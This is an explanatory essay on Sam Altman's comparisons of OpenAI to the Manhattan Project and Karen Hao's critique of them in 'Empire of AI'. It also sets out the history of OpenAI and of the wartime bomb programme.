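# Sam Altman's Manhattan Project and Oppenheimer comparisons in Karen Hao's "Empire of AI"

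## What Altman said and what Hao wrote about it

Since 2015, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has several times compared his company's work to the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs. He has also noted that he shares a birthday with J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the project's weapons laboratory. In her book *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao objected that Altman left out how Oppenheimer spent his later years. Other journalists have called Altman an Oppenheimer, and some accounts do not distinguish their words from his.

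Altman, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and several others launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory intended to be an open counterweight to Google. They announced $1 billion in funding, but only about $130 million arrived, including $45 million from Musk, according to Wink's *Empire of AI*, a blog post of reading notes with the same title as Hao's book. OpenAI's April 2018 charter committed it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2019 it added a for-profit arm and received a first $1 billion from Microsoft. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The team had planned for at most 100,000 users and had a million within five days, Wink notes. By October 2026 an expected stock market listing had been delayed,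 according to Shontell's *Fortune* article *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?* (2026).

Altman, who turned 41 in April 2026, left Stanford University without a degree to start a phone-location company. He was president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches start-ups, from 2014 to 2019, and proposed what became OpenAI during that time. His background is in business and investment, not research. OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with its members, but he was back in the job within five days.

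Hao trained as an engineer and covered AI for *MIT Technology Review* and later for *The Wall Street Journal*. She visited OpenAI's offices in 2019, when few people outside the field had heard of the company, and published a critical profile of it in February 2020. According to Wink's notes, the profile prompted a series of posts by Musk and an email from Altman to his staff about the gap between the company's commitments and its practice.

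*Empire of AI* came out in May 2025. Hao drew on about 300 interviews, as well as correspondence and internal messages, and she tells OpenAI's story as part of a wider argument that AI companies resemble colonial empires. OpenAI declined to cooperate with her, and Altman criticised the book on social media. The book won the National Book Critics Circle Award for Nonfiction and the New York Public Library's Helen Bernstein award for journalism. In November 2025 Hao acknowledged that she had overstated the water use of a data centre in Chile by a factor of a thousand because of a unit conversion error.

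The US Army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942, with British and Canadian partners, at a cost of about $2 billion. At its peak it employed about 130,000 people, most of them at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where they enriched uranium, and at Hanford in Washington State, where they made plutonium. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that Oppenheimer directed from 1943 to 1945, designed and assembled the weapons. The first test, Trinity, took place on 16 July 1945, and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki three weeks later. In a 2018 lecture published by the Atomic Photographers Guild (2023), the historian Richard Rhodes complained that the project "is fading into myth". He said that people remember a small band of scientists on a mesa more than the huge workforce and the vast factories. Anyone who likens a company to the Manhattan Project and then talks about Oppenheimer draws on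 that shortened version.

### The remarks, 2015 to 2026

The earliest comparison on record is in a private email of 25 May 2015, in which Altman asked Musk whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Altman argued from inevitability. He wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better for someone other than Google to get there first. He thought he could recruit many of the best 50 or so people in the field. Under his proposal, a non-profit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, the staff would receive start-up-style rewards if it worked, and the venture would comply with regulation and actively support it. Musk replied that the idea was probably worth a conversation. The exchange became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI.

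Americans have long used "a Manhattan Project for" something as shorthand for any urgent, concentrated effort, and the email need not mean more than that. Altman mentioned neither Oppenheimer nor the bomb. In a follow-up to Musk a month later, he proposed starting with seven to ten people. He took from the wartime project the idea of gathering talent and racing a rival, with Google in place of Germany.

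In 2019 he went further, telling Cade Metz, a technology reporter for *The New York Times*, that the Manhattan Project was a project "on the scale of OpenAI". He explained that he meant the level of ambition to which his company aspired. The phrasing is odd because it measures the atomic bomb programme against OpenAI. Altman also paraphrased Oppenheimer as saying that technology happens because it is possible, and added that they share a birthday, 22 April (1904 for Oppenheimer, 1985 for Altman). Readers learned of all this only in the spring of 2023, after ChatGPT had made Altman famous. He had made the remarks as head of a little-known laboratory, but by then they read like statements from the leader of an industry.

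The later dispute rests more on this conversation than on any other item. It is the one occasion on which Altman, with no reported prompting, linked the Manhattan Project, Oppenheimer and himself. The shared birthday is a coincidence and proves nothing, but people do not usually mention sharing a birthday with someone they would rather not resemble. The paraphrase is more substantive because it cites Oppenheimer in support of the inevitability claim that Altman had made to Musk in his own words four years earlier.

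Within days of the release of Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* in July 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that he had hoped it would inspire a generation of children to become physicists, but that it had "really missed the mark on that". He thought *The Social Network*, the 2010 film about the founding of Facebook, had managed something similar for startup founders. The post contains no comparison with OpenAI or himself, but it is relevant to Hao's complaint because much of Nolan's film covers the government hearing that ended Oppenheimer's public career, and Altman judged the film by whether it would inspire children to become physicists.

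Two months later, New York Magazine published *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023), a long profile whose title many people now associate with Altman. It opens with him on a San Francisco stage in conversation with the Buddhist teacher Jack Kornfield, a scene unrelated to bombs. The headline is the magazine's own. Beneath it, the editors asked what anyone knows about a man who "thinks he knows our future", so they hardly meant the headline as plain praise.

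Altman returned to the subject in July 2025, on the comedian Theo Von's podcast. Von asked whether AI development should slow down. Altman described a race among the leading companies, Fortune (2025) reported, and said that if OpenAI did not move quickly, someone else would, perhaps someone less mindful of the consequences for society. He also spoke of moments in the history of science when scientists look at what they have made and ask, in some alarm, what they have done, and gave the example of the Manhattan Project scientists at the Trinity test. He then offered a less dramatic parallel, the transistor, an electronic switch invented in 1947 that spread into nearly every device.

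In 2019 Altman had used the project as an example of ambition, but here he used it to illustrate the unease of the people who carried it out. He spoke of the scientists as a group and did not single out their director. He also offered the transistor as a parallel, which shows that he was not committed to the bomb as the right precedent. But the two parallels suggest very different futures, and by offering both he left listeners free to choose either.

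In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had spoken with Altman and more than a hundred people close to him. When the reporters appeared on WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, the presenter told them that they compare Altman to Oppenheimer, so this comparison too comes from journalists.

The most recent exchange dates from the start of October 2026 and probably came from *Vanity Fair*'s New Establishment, a list of powerful people. The magazine had revived the list and put Altman at the top, with a cover portrait by Annie Leibovitz that shows him from behind, looking out to sea. LiFO's *Από τον Oppenheimer στον Προμηθέα* (2026), a Greek report whose title means "From Oppenheimer to Prometheus", described the cover and asked who had given a few companies the right to decide how much risk everyone else should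 bear. The exchange appears in 凤凰网's *美媒批OpenAI首席执行官奥尔特曼* (2026), a summary of American press coverage on the Chinese news site Phoenix. The magazine's reporter told Altman that if this was the Manhattan Project, then he was Oppenheimer. Altman answered that AI was the collective work of outstanding scientists and engineers, and added that he did not want to show false modesty. Both remarks are translated from Chinese, so his original English may have differed slightly in meaning.

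In the first half of his answer, Altman declines the role for a reason that a historian of the Manhattan Project would approve of, since no one person built the bomb either. In the second half, he partly takes this back by saying he wants to avoid false modesty, which amounts to claiming a share of the credit. He does not say how large a share, or whether it was Oppenheimer's.

### Has Altman called himself an Oppenheimer?

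In the remarks recorded here, Altman never calls himself an Oppenheimer. He has compared OpenAI to the Manhattan Project, borrowed an idea from Oppenheimer and mentioned that they share a birthday. When a reporter suggested that he resembled Oppenheimer, he neither accepted the comparison nor quite rejected it. He has a habit of coming close to making the comparison himself, but many people attribute more than that to him.

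The Phoenix summary states that Altman has long likened himself to Oppenheimer, but its only evidence from before the *Vanity Fair* interview is the 2015 email, in which he compared a proposed organisation to the Manhattan Project and did not mention Oppenheimer. The summary also describes Peggy Noonan's column of 8 October 2026 in *The Wall Street Journal*, "Sam Altman Is No Oppenheimer", which mocked AI's developers for imagining themselves as Oppenheimer when they are closer to Frankenstein. That may be a fair judgement of the industry, but it overstates what Altman has said about himself, because the comparison to Oppenheimer came largely from magazines.

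### Hao's sentence

Hao's comment is short and more careful than the headlines. In a line that Wink quotes, she writes that Altman "never seemed to add" what happened to Oppenheimer after the bomb. She says Oppenheimer lived with regret for the second half of his life and spent those years "campaigning against the spread of his own creation". Wink introduces the line by saying that Altman loves the Manhattan Project comparison, but "loves" is Wink's summary, and only the words in quotation marks are certainly Hao's.

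In Wink's notes, the line comes after an entry on the development of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Next to it is an entry on the "near zero" chance, as the legend has it, that the Trinity test would kill everyone on Earth, which Wink pairs with current fears about AI. A little further on, Wink cites the *New York* profile for what it revealed about Altman's strained relationship with his sister. Hao was writing about a company whose people talked of catastrophe, and she very likely knew the headline describing its chief executive as the new Oppenheimer. Her narrower complaint was that Altman leaves out part of the story when he tells it.

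Hao's complaint is about something Altman left out, and she is right to say "seemed" because nobody has a transcript of everything he has said. One clear counterexample from before the spring of 2025 would be enough to correct her, but the known remarks from that period contain none. The 2015 email does not mention Oppenheimer. On Oppenheimer, the 2019 conversation covers only the inevitability of technology and a birthday, and the post about the film does not mention the hearing. Her phrase "second half of his life" is imprecise. Oppenheimer was 41 at the Trinity test and died at 62, so the years she means are closer to the last third.

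Hao published the book in May 2025, two months before Altman told Von about scientists who look at their creation and ask what they have done, so she could not have taken that remark into account. It is the closest he has come to supplying what she found missing, but it goes only as far as the scientists watching the test in July 1945.

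## Why Hao reads the comparison as mythmaking for an empire

On its own, Hao's line about Oppenheimer is a small correction to a story Altman tells. It matters more in a book that describes OpenAI and its competitors as empires, because empires have usually told flattering stories about why they deserve their power. The line does not mention empire, so readers have to infer the connection from the rest of what she has written and said.

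### What she means by an empire

Hao defines empire in an extract on the Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao* page. European empires, she writes, seized resources that were not their own and exploited the labour of the people they subjugated. They defended this with ideas about their own superiority and modernity, and defended their quest for power by pointing to other empires: "In an arms race, all bets are off." Dessewffy, in the long and fairly sceptical review *Too early to tell*, finds another feature of empire in the book, control over knowledge and its interpretation.

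She gives an example of each. Residents of Cerrillos, on the outskirts of Santiago, fought Google's plan for a data centre that would have drawn on a rare public source of drinking water. Mophat Okinyi, a Kenyan employed by an outsourcing firm, reviewed 15,000 pieces of sexual content a month to help OpenAI build a filter. He earned less than $13 a day, according to *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025). The civilising mission is OpenAI's promise that AGI will benefit all of humanity. Hao says in *Decolonizing the Future* (Hendrix, 2025) that when she wrote about the Kenyan workers for *The Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI replied that such work was necessary to that mission. Her example of control over knowledge is Timnit Gebru, a researcher who lost her job at Google after co-writing a paper critical of large language models. Her example of rivalry is that OpenAI presented itself from the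 start as the good alternative to Google, much as the British Empire claimed to be better than the Dutch.

Hao originally applied the word "empire" to the AI industry as a whole. In the book she calls each company an empire, and she told Hendrix that this was an important shift. If there are several empires, each can claim to be the moral one and say it must grow to keep the bad ones from winning. Altman's reasoning in his 2015 email to Musk was similar.

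### From a remark to a founding myth

Mythmaking here means telling a selective story about origins or heroes that gives authority to the people who tell it. The facts may all be true. Oppenheimer did direct Los Alamos, and Altman does share his birthday.

Myth differs from analogy, which is a claim of likeness that anyone can check against the record. It also differs from hype, which is an inflated forecast. In July 2017, for example, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk and Brockman that robotics should be "completely solved" within three years, and it was not. Altman's forecast to Donald Trump in January 2025, that the industry would reach AGI during Trump's term, is harder to classify because the term runs until January 2029 and the forecast may still come true. The Japan Times (2025) described it as an appeal to Trump's love of a big story. Myth also differs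 from lying, because the person passing it on may believe it.

With those distinctions in place, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Altman repeats the comparison with the Manhattan Project.
2. The comparison gives OpenAI something it needs.
3. It leaves out what would count against OpenAI.
4. It therefore works as a founding myth.
5. Such myths help an empire justify what it takes.

Hao states the omission outright, and her phrase "never seemed to add" implies that it happened more than once. She also argues at length that AI companies excuse what they take by appealing to a mission, but the myth she has in mind there is AGI itself. In an interview with Drilled, a climate news outlet, she called the promise of AGI "a self-perpetuating myth" that market and political incentives keep alive. The claims that the bomb comparison is useful to OpenAI, that it works as a founding myth, and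 that it is linked to empire are reconstructions of her view. When she explained the empire argument to Hendrix, her historical parallel was the British East India Company. The closest link between the bomb comparison and her empire argument is the arms race in her definition of empire.

Altman repeated the comparison less than Hao's wording suggests. A private email, one conversation with a reporter and a podcast answer over ten years hardly amount to a campaign. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) cites another instance from *The New Yorker*. In 2017 Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace.

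Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* places the podcast remark in a decade of warnings from Altman. In 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in 2023 he signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The claim that Altman repeats the comparison is therefore weak if it refers to the words "Manhattan Project", but much stronger if it refers to the idea of a technology as grave as the bomb.

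### What the comparison does for OpenAI

OpenAI's most obvious early need was people. Before OpenAI launched, Google was bidding more than $2 million a year for Sutskever, Wink notes. OpenAI's standard offer was a base salary of $175,000 and a small stake in Y Combinator's start-ups. A laboratory that cannot match its rival's pay has to offer something else, such as a place in a historic effort. In his 2015 email, Altman mentioned a Manhattan Project alongside his hope of recruiting the field's best researchers. But he was writing to Musk, a possible backer, so it is only a guess that recruits heard the same pitch.

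The case that the comparison served to justify secrecy is weaker. In a 2016 email quoted by Fortune (2024), Sutskever wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". Hao told Drilled that OpenAI spread the idea that open research could be dangerous, so that closing it off looked responsible, and that other companies followed. The Manhattan Project would have suited this argument well, since it is the best-known precedent for keeping science secret because it is dangerous, but Altman does not use it that way in any of his known remarks.

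A race is central to both stories. In February 2016 Musk urged his colleagues to give the company "a high sense of urgency", since the odds of success at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, were rising every year. The Tech Emails Files includes a court exhibit, a message whose writer shares the fear that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship". China became a second rival in July 2017, when Musk forwarded a news article on Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and suggested that this might be another reason to change course. OpenAI (2024) chose which emails to release during its legal fight with Musk, so the February and July emails are not a neutral sample, but they do show that people inside the company talked about a race in private as well as in public.

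The 2017 meeting is the best evidence that Altman used the comparison to seek money. According to OpenAI's own timeline, its staff realised early that year that they would need billions of dollars for computing. If the report is right, Altman told US government officials that same year that China had its own Manhattan Project. US intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme, and one official called the claim a sales pitch. Whether it was also a lie depends on what Altman believed, and he may have exaggerated Beijing's real, public plan in good faith.

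A senior OpenAI executive reportedly proposed a bidding war for the company's technology between the United States, China and Russia. *The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself* quotes the reasoning from *The New Yorker*: "It worked for nuclear weapons, why not AI?" OpenAI described the discussions as an attempt to encourage cooperation between nations, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*. But *The New Yorker*, which reviewed documents from the time, reported that the plan was popular with executives, who dropped it only after employees talked of quitting.

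Other appeals for money did not rely on the comparison to the bomb. In emails that Fortune (2024) reported, Musk wanted to announce $1 billion rather than $100 million to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. When Sutskever asked for hardware in 2017, he compared AI with physics and its particle accelerators, an analogy that supports the same case for size and expense but involves no enemy or weapon.

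The comparison also lends OpenAI authority. The Manhattan Project belonged to a government at war, so a company that resembles it begins to look like a stand-in for the state. Altman has come close to saying this himself. He told *New York* magazine that something like OpenAI is "supposed to be a government project", a remark that Fortune (2023) repeated. In July 2017, Brockman had outlined a three-stage plan that went from non-profit to for-profit to "Government project (when: ??)".

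This is also where the comparison is most awkward for OpenAI. Anyone who says his product is like the bomb is telling people that it is dangerous, and the natural response is to regulate it or take it away from him. Altman did ask for regulation in 2023, when he proposed a licensing agency, safety standards and independent audits to the US Senate. The comparison can also be used against him personally. Sutskever told board members that he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI", according to an adaptation from Hao's book summarised by Slashdot.

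The objection has some force, since a pure marketing device would not carry such risks, but OpenAI's later conduct partly weakens it. Platformer lists the company's lobbying against a California safety bill, its efforts to weaken the European Union's AI Act, and its support for an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm. The Common Reader's *The St. Louisan Who Could Rule the World* observes that Altman now deplores the EU's approach. Talk of grave danger can help a company that wants to be trusted with a technology, even while it resists the rules that others propose. But such talk also has drawbacks. In April 2026, after someone threw a firebomb at his house, Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" about AI, and Platformer pointed out that he and his fellow chief executives had supplied much of it.

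### What Altman leaves out, and whether he believes the story

An omission from a comparison matters only if it bears on the point being made. Altman had no particular reason to mention what the Manhattan Project's scientists did afterwards when he told a reporter that the project matched OpenAI's ambition. He had more reason to mention it when he cited Oppenheimer for the idea that technology happens because it is possible. The later campaigning that Hao describes would make little sense if Oppenheimer had thought that nobody could affect what happens to a technology.

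Deck describes a similar omission in Altman's account of OpenAI's own history. In a 2024 blog post, Altman summed up the company's success in 15 words about deep learning, scale and increasing resources. Hao responds by describing the data workers who made that scale usable. This example supports her argument better than the Oppenheimer line does, because the people left out worked on OpenAI's own products.

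Hao's charge of mythmaking does not depend on Altman being insincere, and she does not insist that he is. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she said it is really hard to tell whether he believes in AGI's promise or has found the belief politically useful. She was less guarded with Drilled, saying that the industry's leaders must be deluding themselves and that the distance between their rhetoric and their beliefs "collapses over time".

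There is some evidence that Altman has thought about the power of such stories. Hao told Democracy Now! that he had reflected on his blog about a saying that the most successful people build religions. In The Singju Post's transcript of the interview, she says he concluded that the best way to build a religion "is actually to build a company". This makes it a little more plausible that he saw what a founding story could do, but it does not show that he chose the Manhattan Project for that purpose.

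### Would someone else have built it anyway?

The most useful idea Altman took from Oppenheimer is the claim that the technology is inevitable. If AI will arrive whatever anyone does, then OpenAI cannot be blamed for its arrival, and all that matters is whether a better or worse company gets there first. Hao told Drilled that inevitability is the "trump card" of any industry that knows it is doing something deeply wrong. This is hard to reconcile with her view, in the same interview, that the leaders have deluded themselves. Sutskever had also long believed that AI was inevitable.

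"Technology happens because it is possible" is ambiguous. Read modestly, it means that somebody will eventually build whatever people can build. That may well be true of AI, but it gives no company a reason to hurry. Altman's argument for speed depends on a much stronger claim, that something very like today's AI would have come at about the same time without OpenAI.

Hao answers that "everything OpenAI did was the opposite of inevitable". She cites a Chinese researcher who told her that nobody outside Silicon Valley would have received more than $1 billion without a clear purpose for it. She also argues that OpenAI created the race. DeepMind already spoke of AGI as its goal, she told Hendrix, but did not treat it as a contest that demanded enormous scale. She points to individual people's choices as well. OpenAI transcribed YouTube videos for training data, while Google, which owns YouTube,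 held back because of its own standards. OpenAI also rushed out ChatGPT, partly because of a false rumour that its competitor Anthropic was working on a chatbot.

An obvious objection is that others were close behind OpenAI. Wink raises it early in his notes on the book, asking whether someone else would have pushed as hard if OpenAI had not. OpenAI's emails give good reason to think so. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, while OpenAI had 600. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, that same year. Hao told Drilled that before ChatGPT the field was heading in "the exact opposite direction", towards smaller models. That was true of some researchers, but Sutskever was already describing experiments at Google that used a hundred times the usual computing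 power.

Still, Google had the chips and the transformer for five years and did not release a chatbot like ChatGPT. According to Wink's notes, its researchers wanted the transformer for search and translation, while Sutskever saw a reason to make it much larger. Google's managers declared a "code red" in December 2022, after ChatGPT came out, and the company announced its own chatbot within months. The speed of that response suggests that Google was technically ready, but also that OpenAI's launch made it hurry. Google's haste therefore does not by itself prove that the race would have happened anyway.

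Hao therefore has the stronger argument about timing and form, which are what her claims are usually about. She told C-VILLE Weekly, in *Karen Hao's new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence*, that "nothing about this form of AI coming to the fore or even existing" was inevitable. Altman's side is stronger on whether large language models would have appeared at all. Nobody can say how much later they would have appeared without OpenAI, but even a few years might have given governments time to prepare.

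The answer has also changed over time. Dessewffy describes how OpenAI's decisions gradually became constraints that no longer looked like choices. Altman's claim was a prediction in 2015. His own company then helped to fulfil it, and by the time of the 2025 podcast the claim fairly described the market.

### Empire is a historical analogy too

Hao objects that Altman borrows prestige from history and leaves out the inconvenient parts. Her own comparison to empire deserves the same scrutiny. She says she did not make it lightly (Oman Observer, *Karen explores AI's role in modern imperialism*, 2025), and she has gathered evidence for it in half a dozen countries.

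Hao's empire argument is weaker on history than on reporting. Dessewffy notes that the book's only explicit historical parallel, the East India Company, is sketchy. Hao told Hendrix that the company turned economic leverage in India into political leverage and finally into rule, but it also had an army that conquered territory. No AI company has anything like that, and Dessewffy accepts that Hao does not use "empire" to mean direct rule or military domination. He wonders whether she has found a new kind of empire or is describing ordinary digital capitalism in more dramatic language. He also argues that the poverty that drew Venezuelans and Kenyans into data work existed before the AI companies arrived, and that the work gave some of them limited control over their lives.

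A more serious omission is the technology itself. Dessewffy writes that Hao treats AGI as an idea people use and spends little time on whether it might arrive, so anyone who expects it tends to look naive or manipulative. This omission has become harder to defend. By April 2026 Platformer could cite an Anthropic model that had found new flaws in decades-old software, and it concluded that the chief executives had been honest about the risks. Hao likens the companies' promises to those of missionaries who offered heaven to the colonised, but people can check what an AI model does, which they could not do with heaven. If the models deliver much of what Altman forecast, the mission is more than a pretext, although this would not settle whether Okinyi was fairly paid.

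Other reviewers have accepted the imperial frame more readily. Science News' *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?* called the book a "jaw-dropping indictment". Reformed Journal's *The rules don't apply. We're not a typical company* took its title from an OpenAI executive's remark and interpreted the company's claim to be exceptional as a way to avoid scrutiny. Deck finds the imperial argument compelling, though he thinks the office intrigue often overshadows it. He adds that OpenAI is not the first Silicon Valley company to resemble a colonial power, and that Hao says little about Google and Meta, which pursued global growth long before OpenAI did.

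Deck's point fits with a doubt about how much Altman's stories matter. Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT's Head Honcho* (2026) argues that the sector will require scale and speed whoever leads it. If that is right, the pressure to expand comes from investors and competitors, and a chief executive who never mentioned Oppenheimer would face it too. Hao, who calls Altman "a once in a generation storytelling talent", could answer that investors first had to be persuaded, and that he was unusually good at persuading them.

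## OpenAI set against the Manhattan Project

When Altman told Metz in 2019 that the Manhattan Project was on the scale of OpenAI, his company had little more than a hundred employees. It has since caught up, at least financially. The historian Alex Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) takes the project's workforce figures from a once-secret personnel report. Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026) gives OpenAI's spending and revenue as the *Financial Times* reported them, and Fortune (2026) gives the company's headcount.

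| | Manhattan Project | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 1942 to 1946 under the Army; about three years to the first test | Since December 2015, with no agreed end |
| Spending | About $2 billion in all (about $30 billion in 2012 prices) | $34 billion in 2025 alone |
| Revenue | None | $13 billion in 2025 |
| People | 125,310 at the peak; about half a million in all by August 1945 | About 4,500 in March 2026, with plans for about 8,000 |
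| Owner | US government | Investors, staff and a non-profit foundation |

The Manhattan Project cost roughly $40 billion at today's prices, so OpenAI now spends nearly as much in a year as the Army spent on the bomb in total. But the American economy was far smaller then. In its peak year the project took about 0.4% of US output, which would be around $120 billion now, more than three times OpenAI's spending in 2025. The B-29 program, which built the aircraft that dropped the bomb, cost more than the bomb itself, at about $3 billion in wartime prices, according to the Veterans Breakfast Club.

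OpenAI's headcount is closer to that of Los Alamos, which Wellerstein puts at a couple of thousand people at most, than to that of the whole Manhattan Project. But the project's total includes the contractors' building crews and plant operators, while OpenAI's leaves out the people who make its chips, build its data centres and label its training data. A fair count would include these workers, such as Mophat Okinyi, the Kenyan reviewer in Hao's book.

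Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on industrial plant. Oak Ridge alone cost nearly $1.2 billion by the end of 1945, according to Brookings. Wellerstein notes in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project* that Los Alamos accounted for about 4% of the total. OpenAI also spends heavily on chips and data centres, so the comparison fits the project's factories better than the scientists at Los Alamos.

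### Who owned it and who profited

The Army hired companies to build and operate the project's plants. Under the best-known contract, the chemical company DuPont built Hanford for its costs plus one dollar. DuPont was still sensitive about charges that it had profiteered during the First World War, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. DuPont also promised to leave the bomb business after the war and offered its patents to the government.

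DuPont's fee was one dollar, although accounts of its payment differ. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, recalled in his memoir, excerpted as *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example*, that the fee was included for purely legal reasons. By his account, the government paid it soon after Japan's surrender, and auditors then asked for 33 cents back because the contract had not run its full term. Time reported instead that DuPont waited years for the dollar. It also reported that the company had just agreed to build a plant for the hydrogen bomb for another dollar, so its promise to leave the business did not last. Other contractors, among them Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman at Oak Ridge, took ordinary fees.

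In a 2015 email to Musk, Altman proposed "startup-like compensation" for OpenAI's staff, whereas most of the academics at Los Alamos earned roughly what their universities had paid them. In spring 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Amazon promised $50 billion of this, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI listing its shares or reaching a technological milestone. In December Greg Brockman told staff in a memo that the company's "north star" was "time-discounted revenue", which presumably means that money counts for less the later it arrives. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, connects the memo with a listing planned for 2027 and with reports that sales growth has stalled.

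Private ownership also makes the work harder to stop. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), the historian Adam Tooze argues that political economy separates AI from the bomb, and cites a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Roosevelt could have cancelled it with little effect on anyone but a few contractors. A government that halted OpenAI would financially hurt Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank and many pension funds.

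Altman does not dispute that the ownership is odd. "In a well-functioning society this would be a government project," he said in an interview at Harvard (Confino, 2024, *Sam Altman has an idea to get AI to 'love humanity'*). Since no government was doing it, he thought it better that it was happening "as an American project". In early 2026 he said again that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", and speculated about nationalisation (Slashdot, *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*). He has held this view for years, and there is no strong reason to doubt his sincerity. The view is also comfortable for him, because OpenAI doesn't have to act on it until a government offers to take over.

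That offer would come late. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, former deputy energy secretary Poneman (2024) points out that the main actors, intellectual property and investment are all in the private sector, and that governments have lost the chance to monopolise AI. In 1942 the US government had almost no private nuclear industry to displace.

### Secrecy and control

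The public does not necessarily control a government project. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American wartime research, warned Roosevelt that defending the budget before a congressional committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy", so the early money came from the president's discretionary funds. Bush guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million, and the project spent five times as much. Wellerstein writes in his essay for the Federation of American Scientists that officials turned away congressmen who tried to investigate, and later let in a small group whose job was to approve the money and keep their colleagues quiet. Fewer than a dozen people decided wartime policy on the bomb. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

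Wellerstein adds that Soviet spies penetrated the project deeply, so the secrecy worked better against Congress than against Stalin.

The public knows much more about OpenAI than it knew about Oak Ridge, because courts have published the founders' emails and former employees talk to reporters. But the public has little control over OpenAI, as was true of the wartime project, and the company's internal check failed in 2023, when the board could not make Altman's dismissal last. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of leading AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. She argues that each of them can also make decisions alone that could harm millions, although the harm from AI would come later and through other people's misuse of a released model. Unlike a president, they do not face elections.

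### The race with Germany

Fear of a German bomb started the work. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote that an atomic bomb would probably kill many civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. But they saw no good alternative to building it, because Germany might be building one too and the only effective reply would be a counter-threat. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, finds this reasoning eerily similar to what AI developers say now.

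In June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb, according to a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the physicists involved expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The Allies did not know this at the time. In November 1944 an American intelligence team in Strasbourg found papers showing that German research was still at an early stage, but Groves wanted more proof, and work at Los Alamos continued as fast as before.

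Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after hearing that the Germans had given up their bomb program. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

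Some of those who stayed raised objections. In June 1945, a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. The Franck Report warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race. A panel of four senior scientists, Oppenheimer among them, advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. In July, 70 scientists signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the terms of surrender and refused them, but the petition probably never reached him.

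The bomb began as a deterrent against Germany and became a weapon for use on Japan, a change Wellerstein calls "mission creep". Few people with any power questioned it.

OpenAI has also drifted, from a non-profit counterweight to Google to a company guided by revenue. But its original rival was real, and Google could plausibly have reached AGI first. The Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" that Altman reportedly warned of in 2017 is a closer match for the imagined German bomb, since it also seems not to have existed. The physicists of 1940 had better grounds for their mistake, because nuclear fission was a German discovery and their country was at war.

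OpenAI's dissenters have had more freedom than Rotblat. Jan Leike, who co-led its work on controlling future superhuman systems, resigned in 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Confino reported. Employees who talked of quitting also stopped the plan for a bidding war between governments. They can do this because competitors would quickly hire them, but that also means any single resignation does less to slow the industry.

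Money complicates the moral comparison too. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (2023), Michael Nielsen, a physicist who once worked at Los Alamos, recalls meeting a senior person from an AI start-up at a party who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50%. Asked why they worked there, the person said that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". Nielsen says this was unusually stark, and one person's answer is little evidence about a whole profession. Still, a nice house would have been a strange reason to work at Los Alamos, where the Army provided the housing and only senior staff had bathtubs.

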